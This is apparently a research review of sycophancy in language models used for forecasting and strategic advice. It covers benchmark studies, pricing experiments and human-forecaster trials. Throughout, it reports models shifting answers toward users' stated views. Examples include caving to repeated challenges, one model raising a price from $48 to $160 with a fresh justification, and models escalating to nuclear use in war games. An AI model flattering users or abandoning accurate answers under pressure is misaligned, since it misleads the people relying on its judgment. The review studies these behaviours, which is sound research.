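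All six models in the main results shifted significantly further toward the user's opinion than toward a third party's, but the difference varied widely. If the logarithms are natural, a model that answers 60 percent after hearing a third party's opinion would answer about 62 percent after hearing the same opinion from the user if it were as sycophantic as Claude Haiku 4.5, and about 83 percent if it were as sycophantic as the smallest Llama model. The third-party comparison matters most for GPT-4o mini. Its average shifts would move an answer of 60 percent, given without hearing any opinion, to 67 percent after a third party's opinion and 69 percent after the user's. A test without the third-party comparison would have attributed all nine points to sycophancy.

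Shifting toward the user's view had mixed effects on Bayesian error. When a model had already updated too far, the shift necessarily raised the error because it moved the answer further from the target. When a model had updated too little, the shift could either reduce the error or overshoot, and on balance it reduced the error in all six models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the error rose by about 3 points when it had over-updated and fell by about 9 when it had under-updated, leaving almost no overall change.

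The Bayes-consistent figure has two weaknesses as a target. It is based on the evidence alone, so a model that rightly gives some weight to an expert's opinion can appear to make an error. It also depends on the model's own priors, which were poor. Under the simplest way of asking, they had a Brier score of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50 percent.

The conversation task is the closest of the three to strategic judgment, because the model must predict what other people will do from an incomplete record. It uses 500 excerpts from real and staged exchanges, including Wikipedia disputes that might end in a personal attack. But Atwell and colleagues pool its results with those for moral judgments and cultural norms, and the pooled results do not show whether models are more or less sycophantic when they forecast. Another language model wrote the evidence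 for the conversations, and reviewers judged only 77 percent of it high quality.

### The user compared with other sources

Shapira and colleagues extended the comparison to more credible sources and to newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). They took exam questions that each model had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

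The models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than the same claim from a neutral third party, which fits Atwell and colleagues' finding. But they followed apparently credible outside sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

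These models respond to credibility, unlike the small ones Wang and colleagues tested. The newer models may be better at using credibility cues. The difference may also come from the prompts, since Wang and colleagues' users vouched for their own expertise, while Shapira and colleagues' prompts attributed the claim to an outside authority or stated its record.

Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy on factual questions as a failure of in-context updating, which is how a model revises its answers using information in the conversation. In their view, the model gives the user's claim too much weight, as it might with any weak source. To test whether seeking the user's approval also plays a part, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

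That result counts against the idea that a model adjusts its answer to please whoever is reading. It does not rule out human ratings as a cause, because a habit learned from ratings could persist when the user is absent. Both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged flattery.

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by ignoring all suggestions, including correct ones. In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and the added claim supported the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic, but it also accepted good corrections much less often. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the user and the credible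 source, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

To test whether sycophancy and following reliable sources share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of learned numbers in each of two small open models to zero, choosing those whose removal they expected to reduce sycophancy most. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became less responsive to credible sources, including those correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 numbers were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so the two behaviours share some but not all of their mechanism.

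This means that a model adjusted to resist users' opinions might also fail to take account of facts they supply. If an analyst learned from a reliable source that the troop trains were carrying a training brigade and told the model, the model might still keep its earlier estimate. The overlap may not extend to every kind of sycophancy, though. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for a user's work or validation of their moral views.

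### A business case: setting a price

Business decisions often have several defensible answers. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations. The brief gave a $12 unit cost, a target profit margin and competitors' price ranges. With no suggestion in the prompt, Claude recommended about $64 on average and GPT about $57.

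The researchers then added a sentence saying that someone had suggested a particular price. When the suggestion came with the brief, Claude moved part of the way toward it, and moved further when the source was more credible. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's average by $2.66 if it came from an intern and by $7.92 if it came from the consulting firm McKinsey. GPT raised its price by about $11 when the suggestion was $70, regardless of who made it. Absurd suggestions of $10 and $1,000 had less influence, each moving Claude's average by less than a dollar and GPT's by a little over five dollars.

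A suggestion can also make an answer look firmer without changing it. Claude's median price was already $65, and it gave exactly that figure in 33 percent of runs. When the prompt said that McKinsey had suggested $65, the share rose to 68 percent, while the average barely moved. A manager who tested the answer by asking several times would find it more consistent, despite having no new information about the shirt or its market.

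Timing mattered most for Claude. In another version of the test, the model first gave its own price, and the user then asked whether it was sure and relayed the suggested price. After one such challenge, Claude switched to exactly the suggested price in at least 97 percent of conversations when the suggestion was $52, $65 or $78, compared with 15 to 43 percent when the same suggestions came with the brief. In one conversation it went from $48 to $160 at an intern's suggestion and wrote a new justification that placed the shirt in the luxury range. GPT also moved when challenged, but less.

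This is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence, because an intern's suggestion is equally informative about the right price whether it arrives before or after the model has answered, and the challenge adds only the user's doubt. Repeating the challenge also had an effect. Claude accepted $160 in about 13 percent of conversations after one challenge and in 83 percent after up to five, although every challenge made the same suggestion. Claude resisted a price below cost much better, accepting $10 at any point in only 13 percent of conversations.

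The user in these prompts always passes on someone else's suggestion, so the test cannot show how much further the models would have moved for the user's own view. It is relevant to Cheng and Reshidi's prediction that models shift their answers more toward the user's view when they are more uncertain. When Cohen and Hage-Youssef made the figures in the brief vague or left some out, suggestions that came with the brief had largely the same influence. They did not repeat the challenges with these briefs.

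### Models from late 2026

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) included a test of sycophancy in its comparison of nine recent models. The researchers asked the models for probabilities on seven technology forecasts, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040. In some prompts, the user claimed to work in the field and gave an optimistic or a sceptical view. The researchers also asked for the odds that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and in some prompts the user said they were about to invest in an AI company.

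The score is the average shift toward the user's view, as a percentage of the largest shift possible in that direction. A model that answers 60 percent on its own can rise by 40 points or fall by 60, so a rise to 64 percent or a fall to 54 percent would each count as 10 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored lowest, at 9, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 10. A DeepSeek model scored highest, at 35.

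On the forecasts, Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini shifted further toward sceptics than toward believers, a difference the averages do not show. They used 1 to 7 percent of the available room when the user was a believer and 22 to 34 percent when the user was a sceptic. From a starting answer of 60 percent, they would tell a believer 60 to 63 percent and a sceptic 40 to 47 percent. The DeepSeek model used about half the room in both directions, so it would tell a believer roughly 80 percent and a sceptic roughly 30 percent. If the pattern for Claude and Gemini held for warnings of attack, those models would give more support to an analyst who doubted a warning than to one who raised it.

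Some of this movement may be justified, because a user who works in the field may know something the model does not, and Phan and colleagues have no third-party version for comparison. The investment question avoids this problem because a plan to buy shares is not evidence about the market. But in earlier trials, users who planned to bet against AI companies also got lower estimates of a crash, so some of the shift may come from a tendency to argue against the user's plan. The researchers also chose the seven forecasts because models' answers had moved in both directions, so the scores do not show how often sycophancy occurs on ordinary questions.

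In its own assessment, Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, although excessively discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the same model adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time. Both findings can be true, because the older model may have been worse, or the newer one may have improved mainly in flattery and not in how it handles factual claims.

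### Geopolitical questions

It is hard to find tests that give a model a user's probability for a real geopolitical event and measure how far the model's forecast moves. *Poli-Bias* (2026) comes close by comparing a model's analyses of the same conflict for a user from the aggressor country, a user from the target country and a neutral user. An analysis that becomes more favourable to the user's own country scores +1, one that becomes less favourable scores −1, and anything else scores 0. For each comparison, the model's sycophancy index is the average score over 256 pairs of answers.

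The user's nationality is useful to test because it is weak evidence about the conflict, so a model has little good reason to change its analysis in response. An index near zero could mean either that the model ignored nationality or that its shifts in the two directions cancelled out. The index also measures how favourable an analysis is, not how probable the model considers an event, so a model could describe the large country more favourably to one of its citizens and still give everyone the same probability of an attack.

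In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models escalated to nuclear use despite the taboo against it, although all-out strategic attacks were rare, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Each model was playing a leader in a contest with a winner, with no user whose view it could follow or resist, so these choices do not measure the advice it would give. The results also varied with the setting, as Claude won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. To measure advice, a researcher could describe the same crisis on behalf of an official who favours a strike and one who opposes it, then compare the recommendations.

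## Experiments in which people forecast with a language model

Tests of models measure how far an answer shifts toward the user's view, but not what the user does with the answer. To study that, researchers have people forecast real events with a model's help and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The outcomes do not exist when the forecasts are made, so nobody can do well by remembering them or looking them up.

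For *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 online participants make forecasts with a language model. On 21 November 2023, they forecast six numbers for the end of December: a US transport share index, the dollar's price in roubles, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea that month, the number of commercial flights in operation, the number of AI papers posted on a research site that month, and Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the computing power behind the currency. Each participant earned $5, and the most accurate had a chance of a $100 prize.

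The study randomly assigned each participant one of three assistants, and everyone had to send theirs at least one message on a page that looked like ChatGPT. The careful assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, instructed to act as a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. That meant starting from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), weighing the evidence on both sides and giving a range. The biased assistant used the same model, but its instructions encouraged overconfidence and neglect of base rates. The control group got an older, much weaker model instructed not to give forecasts. GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023.

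Schoenegger and colleagues measured the gap between each forecast and the outcome. They trimmed extreme values and divided each gap by the standard deviation of the control group's gaps on the same question, so that they could compare questions in different units, such as flights and roubles. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24 percent lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28 percent lower). The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance.

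The Bitcoin question distorts this comparison. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, a far smaller number. The median forecast among users of the biased assistant was five orders of magnitude higher and closer to the truth. Without that question, the average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the careful assistant and 0.47 with the biased one. Users of both assistants still had smaller errors than the control group, but those with the careful assistant now did better than those with the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues decided on this exclusion only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants needs a new test.

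### Why a biased assistant helped

The researchers also asked GPT-4-Turbo the six questions directly, under each set of instructions. The careful version's answers were closer to the truth every time.

| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error in control group | Error with careful assistant | Error with biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
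| Migrants arriving by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar in roubles | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The assistants' accuracy does not explain how accurately people forecast. On the flights question, the biased assistant's answer was 46 percent too high and the careful assistant's was only 4 percent too high, yet people who used the biased assistant made smaller errors. Noise may explain part of this mismatch, because the model's answers varied from run to run and participants could have received different numbers.

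One likely explanation is that the assistants gave people a sense of scale. Few people know whether the number of flights in operation is in the thousands or the millions, and they can learn that from a figure that is 46 percent too high. This explanation fits the migrant question less well, because a forecast 471 percent too high is further from the true figure than a guess of zero. People with the biased assistant still did about as well as the control group on that question, so either many of them ignored the number or the control group's own guesses were often far too high. The biased assistant's users did worse than the control group on the rouble question, where people could easily have found the current rate.

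Schoenegger and colleagues suggest instead that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. Their design cannot test this because the control assistant was both weaker than the others and instructed not to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the study does not isolate the mechanism behind the gain. A follow-up could have one group talk to GPT-4-Turbo with forecasts banned and show another group the model's forecasts without a conversation. If the forecasts alone helped as much as the full conversation, the sense of scale would be the better explanation.

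The biased assistant reduced individual errors but may have increased the group's. Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast in each condition as the group's forecast. Without the Bitcoin question, the average error of these medians was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. The biased assistant could have increased the group's error by giving people correlated errors, since its own forecasts were all too high. With the Bitcoin question included, the biased assistant's group had the most accurate medians, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about group forecasts.

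They also found no sign that weaker forecasters gained more than stronger ones, but they had measured each person's skill only roughly, with a few quick questions.

None of this shows whether the assistants corrected people's leanings or reinforced them, because the researchers did not record forecasts before the chat. Suppose people without useful advice misjudge the number of brigades at a border by 3 on average, and people with an assistant misjudge it by 2. That difference could arise because everyone with an assistant moved one brigade closer to the truth, or because most moved much closer while those who started far too high became more extreme.

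The experiment also lacked a group with no model. The researchers gave the control group a weak chatbot so that everyone would put in similar effort, but that chatbot could itself have misled people. They accept that their data cannot rule out a harmful effect compared with working alone, although they think it unlikely. The biased assistant's instructions did not depend on what the user believed, so its effect is evidence about a model with its own errors rather than a sycophantic one.

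### Executives and the Nvidia share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment that did record forecasts before and after the advice, and its results point the other way. Nearly 300 managers and executives took part, though a news report that describes the design in detail, *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), gives the number as over 300.

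The executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, an AI chipmaker, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. They were then randomly split into two groups. One group discussed the stock with peers, while the other consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

Both groups started with similar expectations. After the consultation, the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the peer group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than its original ones, and the peer group's turned out to be more accurate.

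ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the experimenters treated as a sign of overconfidence. Decimals are weak evidence of overconfidence, because someone who copies $152.37 from a chatbot may be no surer of it than of the $150 they wrote before.

Sycophancy could explain the rise in the ChatGPT group's forecasts if most executives already expected the share price to go up. If four in five did, and ChatGPT pushed everyone $8.50 further in the direction they already leaned, the average would rise by $5.10. Trend-following would produce the same average by pushing everyone upward. The experimenters could tell the two apart by checking whether executives who had expected a fall lowered their forecasts, as sycophancy predicts, or raised them, as trend-following predicts. The published averages do not show which happened. The sycophancy explanation also requires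 that the executives revealed their view to ChatGPT, or at least asked a leading question.

Çelebi's account gives five explanations, none of which is sycophancy. The most relevant here is that ChatGPT relied on historical data about a rising share price and probably encouraged people to extend the trend. Two others are that executives gave too much weight to ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers, and that ChatGPT lacked the wariness people feel when a price has climbed very high. The last two are that the peer discussions exposed people to different views and made them reluctant to look naive.

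ChatGPT had no live market data in this experiment. This could explain why its advice was poor, but it less easily explains why the advice was optimistic. A model that knew only an older, lower price would tend to pull forecasts down. Old data would push forecasts up if the model had learned from the rally and the enthusiasm around it, but that would again be trend-following.

The finding about accuracy depends on one share's price on one day. If both groups had started with an average forecast of $150 and the share had ended the month at $147, the ChatGPT group would have gone from $3 too high to about $8 too high, while the peer group would have ended less than $1 too high. With the same forecasts but a final price of $156, the ChatGPT group would have been less than $1 too low and the peer group more than $8 too low, making ChatGPT look like the better adviser. Recruiting more executives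 would not help, since they would all face the same outcome. The finding that ChatGPT raised forecasts is more reliable because it does not depend on the final price, but it also covers only one famous, fast-rising share.

The experiment also had no group that reconsidered alone, so it does not show how much of either group's revision came from the advice and how much from second thoughts. It does show that the executives would have done better that month by talking to one another than by asking ChatGPT, which is useful to a firm choosing between the two.

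### How much weight people give to advice

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how far people moved toward numerical advice. In their City Manager Game, 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, received numbers that the researchers controlled, and submitted a final forecast. The game attributed the advice to an organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

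Liu and Sinchaisri describe the final forecast as a weighted average of the person's initial forecast and the recommendations. When people saw recommendations from both AI sources, they gave their initial forecast about a third of the weight. With that weighting, an analyst who first forecast 14 brigades and then saw a recommendation of 11 from both systems would revise the forecast to about 12.

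With these weights, about two-thirds of any sycophantic shift in the advice would reach the final forecast. If both systems had shifted their answers 2 brigades toward the analyst's estimate, to 13, the analyst's final forecast would be about 13.3 instead of 12. That assumes people would trust the shifted answers as much as the unshifted ones. The game cannot test this assumption, and it included no conversation in which a model could produce arguments for its answer.

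In some rounds, people had to take an extra step to get the personal assistant's advice. Some did not try, and others tried without success. An organisation that wants to correct for the advice its staff get from their own chatbots therefore can't assume that they have all seen it. Suppose the right answer is 11 brigades, and the organisation knows that a popular chatbot gives 13. It could have its own system give 9, so that an analyst who averaged the two would arrive at 11, but an analyst who never opened the chatbot would be left with 9. In the game, a policy of this type reduced the average error but did not eliminate it, partly because people also held on to their initial forecasts.

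Numerical forecasts are easier to average than verbal ones. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which an opaque algorithm gave people qualitative recommendations about which outcome was more likely. It concludes that people may not treat such advice as a signal with a known likelihood ratio. An analyst who reads that an attack is "more likely" does not know whether to double the odds or barely change them, and a model's prose often doesn't make this clear.

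### Using a model to check a guess

The strongest hint that a model can reinforce a forecaster's errors comes from a small pilot by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. The questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet can be read as a probability. They covered economics, business and international relations, and were resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, but each person entered their own probabilities.

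Ming then sorted the people who had a model into three groups according to how they had used it.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
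| Models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

People who had a model averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without one. Nine of those with a model did far worse than the people working alone, so reporting only the average would give the misleading impression that models simply help a little.

The people who checked their guesses did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. A forecaster has to be confidently wrong fairly often to score that badly. For example, someone who puts 90 percent on one side of each of ten questions and is wrong on four scores 0.33. We would expect this result if the model reinforced people's existing views, and Ming's notes suggest that these people used it to support their reasoning instead of challenging it.

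But Ming did not assign anyone to a way of working, and published no scores for the guesses people held before consulting the model. The nine may already have been overconfident before they consulted it. However, no comparable cluster of very poor forecasters shows up among the people without a model. Their average has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.144 to 0.150, which implies that they all scored almost the same. That is surprising, since different teams answered different random sets of ten questions. Ming describes the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

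The people who reasoned back and forth with the model tended to leave the data to it and explore what might make the forecast wrong. They scored higher than other model users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people working alone, but not among model users as a whole.

Thirty other participants used a model that Ming had adjusted to ask questions and withhold answers. Those who would probably have adopted its answers, had it given any, scored 0.149, about the same as people without a model. The gain for similar participants in the main experiment therefore seems to have come from copying the answer rather than from thinking harder. This is the opposite of what Schoenegger and colleagues suggested, though the model that withheld answers was also the weakest of those in the pilot. Participants rated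 their satisfaction with it at 1 to 2 out of 10.

### How accurate the models are on their own

Copying a language model's forecast helps only if the model is more accurate than the person. That was doubtful for most questions when Schoenegger and colleagues ran their experiment. Two of them had earlier found that GPT-4's forecasts in a real tournament were significantly less accurate than the median forecast of a human crowd, and not significantly more accurate than guessing without information.

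The forecasting platform Metaculus has since run a series of tournaments in which AI systems compete with a team of ten professional forecasters on live questions. The systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the table, a score of zero means that a team of the best systems did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means that it did worse.

| Tournament | AI team's average score per question |
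|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest report, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), finds that the professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring. The forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition that August. He works with a company that makes one such system.

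Most of the top systems wrap one or more language models in software that searches for news, breaks the question into parts and combines several forecasts, which an analyst doesn't get by opening a chat window. Metaculus also enters plain models that receive a news summary and one standard prompt. In spring 2026, none of these plain models reached the top ten, for the first time in the series. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects them to match the best humans by the end of 2026.

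The best systems also match people on ForecastBench, another ongoing comparison. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the different questions. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) to comparing improving AI systems with a two-year-old human record. That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the professionals and the AI systems answered the same questions in the same season.

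A bigger problem with ForecastBench for analysts is that forecasters can see a recent market price on its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, the benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These are medians over 30 runs, so the newest models may do better, and the superforecasters had the price too. But an analyst who asks about troop trains on a remote border will seldom have a market price to give the model.

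### When deferring pays

People in Ming's pilot who worked without a model could have cut their Brier score by more than 60 percent by submitting the average model's forecasts instead. The Metaculus professionals would have gained almost nothing by adopting the AI team's forecasts, although combining the two sets might still help where their errors differ. Nvidia's share price is hard for any adviser to predict because the current price already reflects what traders expect. ChatGPT could therefore do little to improve the accuracy of the executives' forecasts but could easily reduce it.

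The AI systems in the Metaculus tournaments forecast without being given a user's opinion, and being given one could make their forecasts less accurate. Suppose a model would put the chance of an attack at 40 percent, but the analyst using it says 75. The least and most sycophantic models in CheatBench shifted by 9 and 35 percent of the available room, which here is the 60 points between 40 and 100 percent. Shifts that large would move the model's answer to 45 or 61 percent. If the analyst then kept a third of the weight on their own view, as people did in the City Manager Game, they would end up at 55 percent with the less sycophantic model and 66 percent with the more sycophantic one, compared with 52 percent if the model had not shifted. In this example, even the more sycophantic model's advice would bring the analyst's estimate down from 75 percent.

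Good scores on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to the questions that decision-makers most want answered. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that still need testing. For example, an official deciding whether to reinforce a border wants to know how likely an attack is with reinforcements and without them. The official can only do one or the other, so at least one of the two forecasts can never be scored.

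## Experiments on whether advice strengthens an initial leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a model pushes people further in the direction they already lean, a question the forecasting experiments left open. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 American adults online and gave each ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of thirty. They took the set from an earlier economics paper, which kept them from picking tasks that suited a particular result. The tasks include sharing money with a stranger, splitting savings between a bank account and shares, and estimating a tax bill.

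After reading about a decision, participants clicked a button to show which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice, either immediately or after talking with a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Each participant experienced all three conditions over the ten tasks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had only the information participants gave it. The researchers supplied an opening message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, and about six in seven participants sent it unedited. The conversations lasted three minutes on average.

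The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also instructed, in one extra sentence, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62 percent of its arguments supporting the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic chatbot.

### Opposite-leaning groups moved closer together

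Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices in standard deviations to pool tasks with answers in dollars, hours and percentages. Without a chat, people who leaned toward the higher option made choices 1.03 standard deviations above those of people who leaned toward the lower one. The standard chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 and raised the second group's by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the narrowing but did not push the groups further apart than they were without a chat.

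In a survey of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart. Only 10 percent predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The researchers may have been more pessimistic because the survey mentioned sycophancy before the prediction questions.

Part of the 0.22 convergence arises because three of the tasks allow only two answers, such as cooperating or defecting. A person who already favours one answer cannot move further toward it, so any change of mind brings the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the three choices with people's certainty about which answer was better, the convergence fell to about 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

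People who chatted also had three more minutes to think than people who did not. The researchers found no link between the length of a chat and convergence, but this is a weak test because nearly all chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. The more sycophantic chats were just as long and produced almost no convergence, which is a better reason to doubt that extra time explains the result. Time may still have contributed, and researchers could measure how much by adding a group that spent three minutes thinking alone.

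The content of the conversations seems to have mattered more. People with opposite leanings ended up closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more checkable facts. The balance of arguments also predicted convergence better than flattery did. These are correlations within the experiment, and participants partly determined what the chatbot talked about.

### Beliefs, market forecasts and games

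The set includes a few tasks that resemble parts of strategic judgment. In the belief-updating task, one bag holds 60 percent red marbles and another holds 40 percent. The second bag is twice as likely to be chosen, and a marble drawn from the chosen bag is red. The prior odds of the first bag are 0.5 and the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the posterior odds are 0.75 and the correct probability that the first bag was chosen is 43 percent. In the market task, participants forecast what $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will be worth after three years.

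Four tasks are strategic in the economist's sense, because the best choice depends on what someone else does. Participants guessed a number that should equal 40 percent of another player's guess, chose how much to put into a shared fund, decided whether to cooperate with a partner, and decided whether to tell a customer that an investment was poor. The table shows how much each chatbot changed the gap between groups with opposite leanings. For tasks with only two answers, the gap is measured in certainty. Some tasks belong to more than one category.

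| Tasks | Number of tasks | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Margin of error (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | −0.14 | 0.00 | ±0.07 |
| With a correct answer, including belief updating | 7 | −0.18 | −0.04 | ±0.16 |
| Financial, including the market forecast | 5 | −0.15 | −0.12 | ±0.17 |
| Strategic | 4 | −0.12 | −0.09 | ±0.22 |
| Moral | 8 | −0.07 | +0.08 | ±0.14 |

The estimate for the strategic tasks is close to the overall average, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be a modest divergence. Results for single tasks are even less certain, because only about 170 people did each task under each condition. The standard chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even a marginally significant divergence asked how much people would pay for coffee, so neither belief updating nor the market forecast showed a clear divergence.

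Players in these games also know the rules and everyone's payoffs, but the analyst watching the troop trains has to infer what the other government wants.

On the financial tasks, almost all the convergence came from people who leaned toward the higher option, such as a larger investment in shares or a higher market forecast. They moved down by 0.17, while people who leaned toward the lower option did not move up. A chatbot with a cautious slant could produce this pattern, just as an optimistic slant could explain why ChatGPT raised the executives' forecasts of Nvidia's share price.

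### Accuracy and confidence

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgment. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, where they could check this directly, the standard chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced them by 0.10 in a simple comparison, but after adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the reduction was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

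For the other tasks, the main evidence is convergence, which does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose two people in the marble task estimate 40 and 60 percent. Both tell the chatbot about the red marble but forget to mention that the second bag was more likely to be chosen. The chatbot answers 60 percent, which is correct for the problem they described. If the first person moves to 55 percent and the second stays at 60, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but their average error rises from about 10 points to about 15.

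Both chatbots also made people more certain of their decisions. On the tasks with a correct answer, certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations with the standard chatbot and 0.17 with the more sycophantic one, after the same adjustment. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much as the standard one but improved accuracy no more, and possibly less.

Participants also reported how sure they were that the right answer lay above or below a fixed threshold, such as sending more than half the money. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot pushed groups with opposite leanings apart by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. The standard chatbot brought them slightly closer or left them unchanged, depending on the adjustment. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot made much the same choices as people without advice, but the two sides were further apart in their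 confidence. An official affected this way might make the same decision about reinforcing a border but be harder to talk out of it when new reports arrive.

### Guessing a rule from the model's examples

Batista and Griffiths found a much less favourable result for a standard model. They gave 557 people a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even.

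Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by 2" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. 2-8-14 is more useful because it rules out the guess. The researchers varied how the model produced its sequences.

| Instructions to the model | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Take random even-number sequences from a list | 29.5% |
| Choose sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
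| Praise the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Choose sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further instructions (default) | 5.9% |

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. On a scale of 0 to 100, it rose by 5.4 points with the default model and by 9.5 points when the sequences fitted the guess. It fell by 20.6 points when the sequences contradicted the guess and by 56.8 points with random sequences. Much of the drop in the random group was warranted, since about seven in ten people in it still had the wrong rule at the end.

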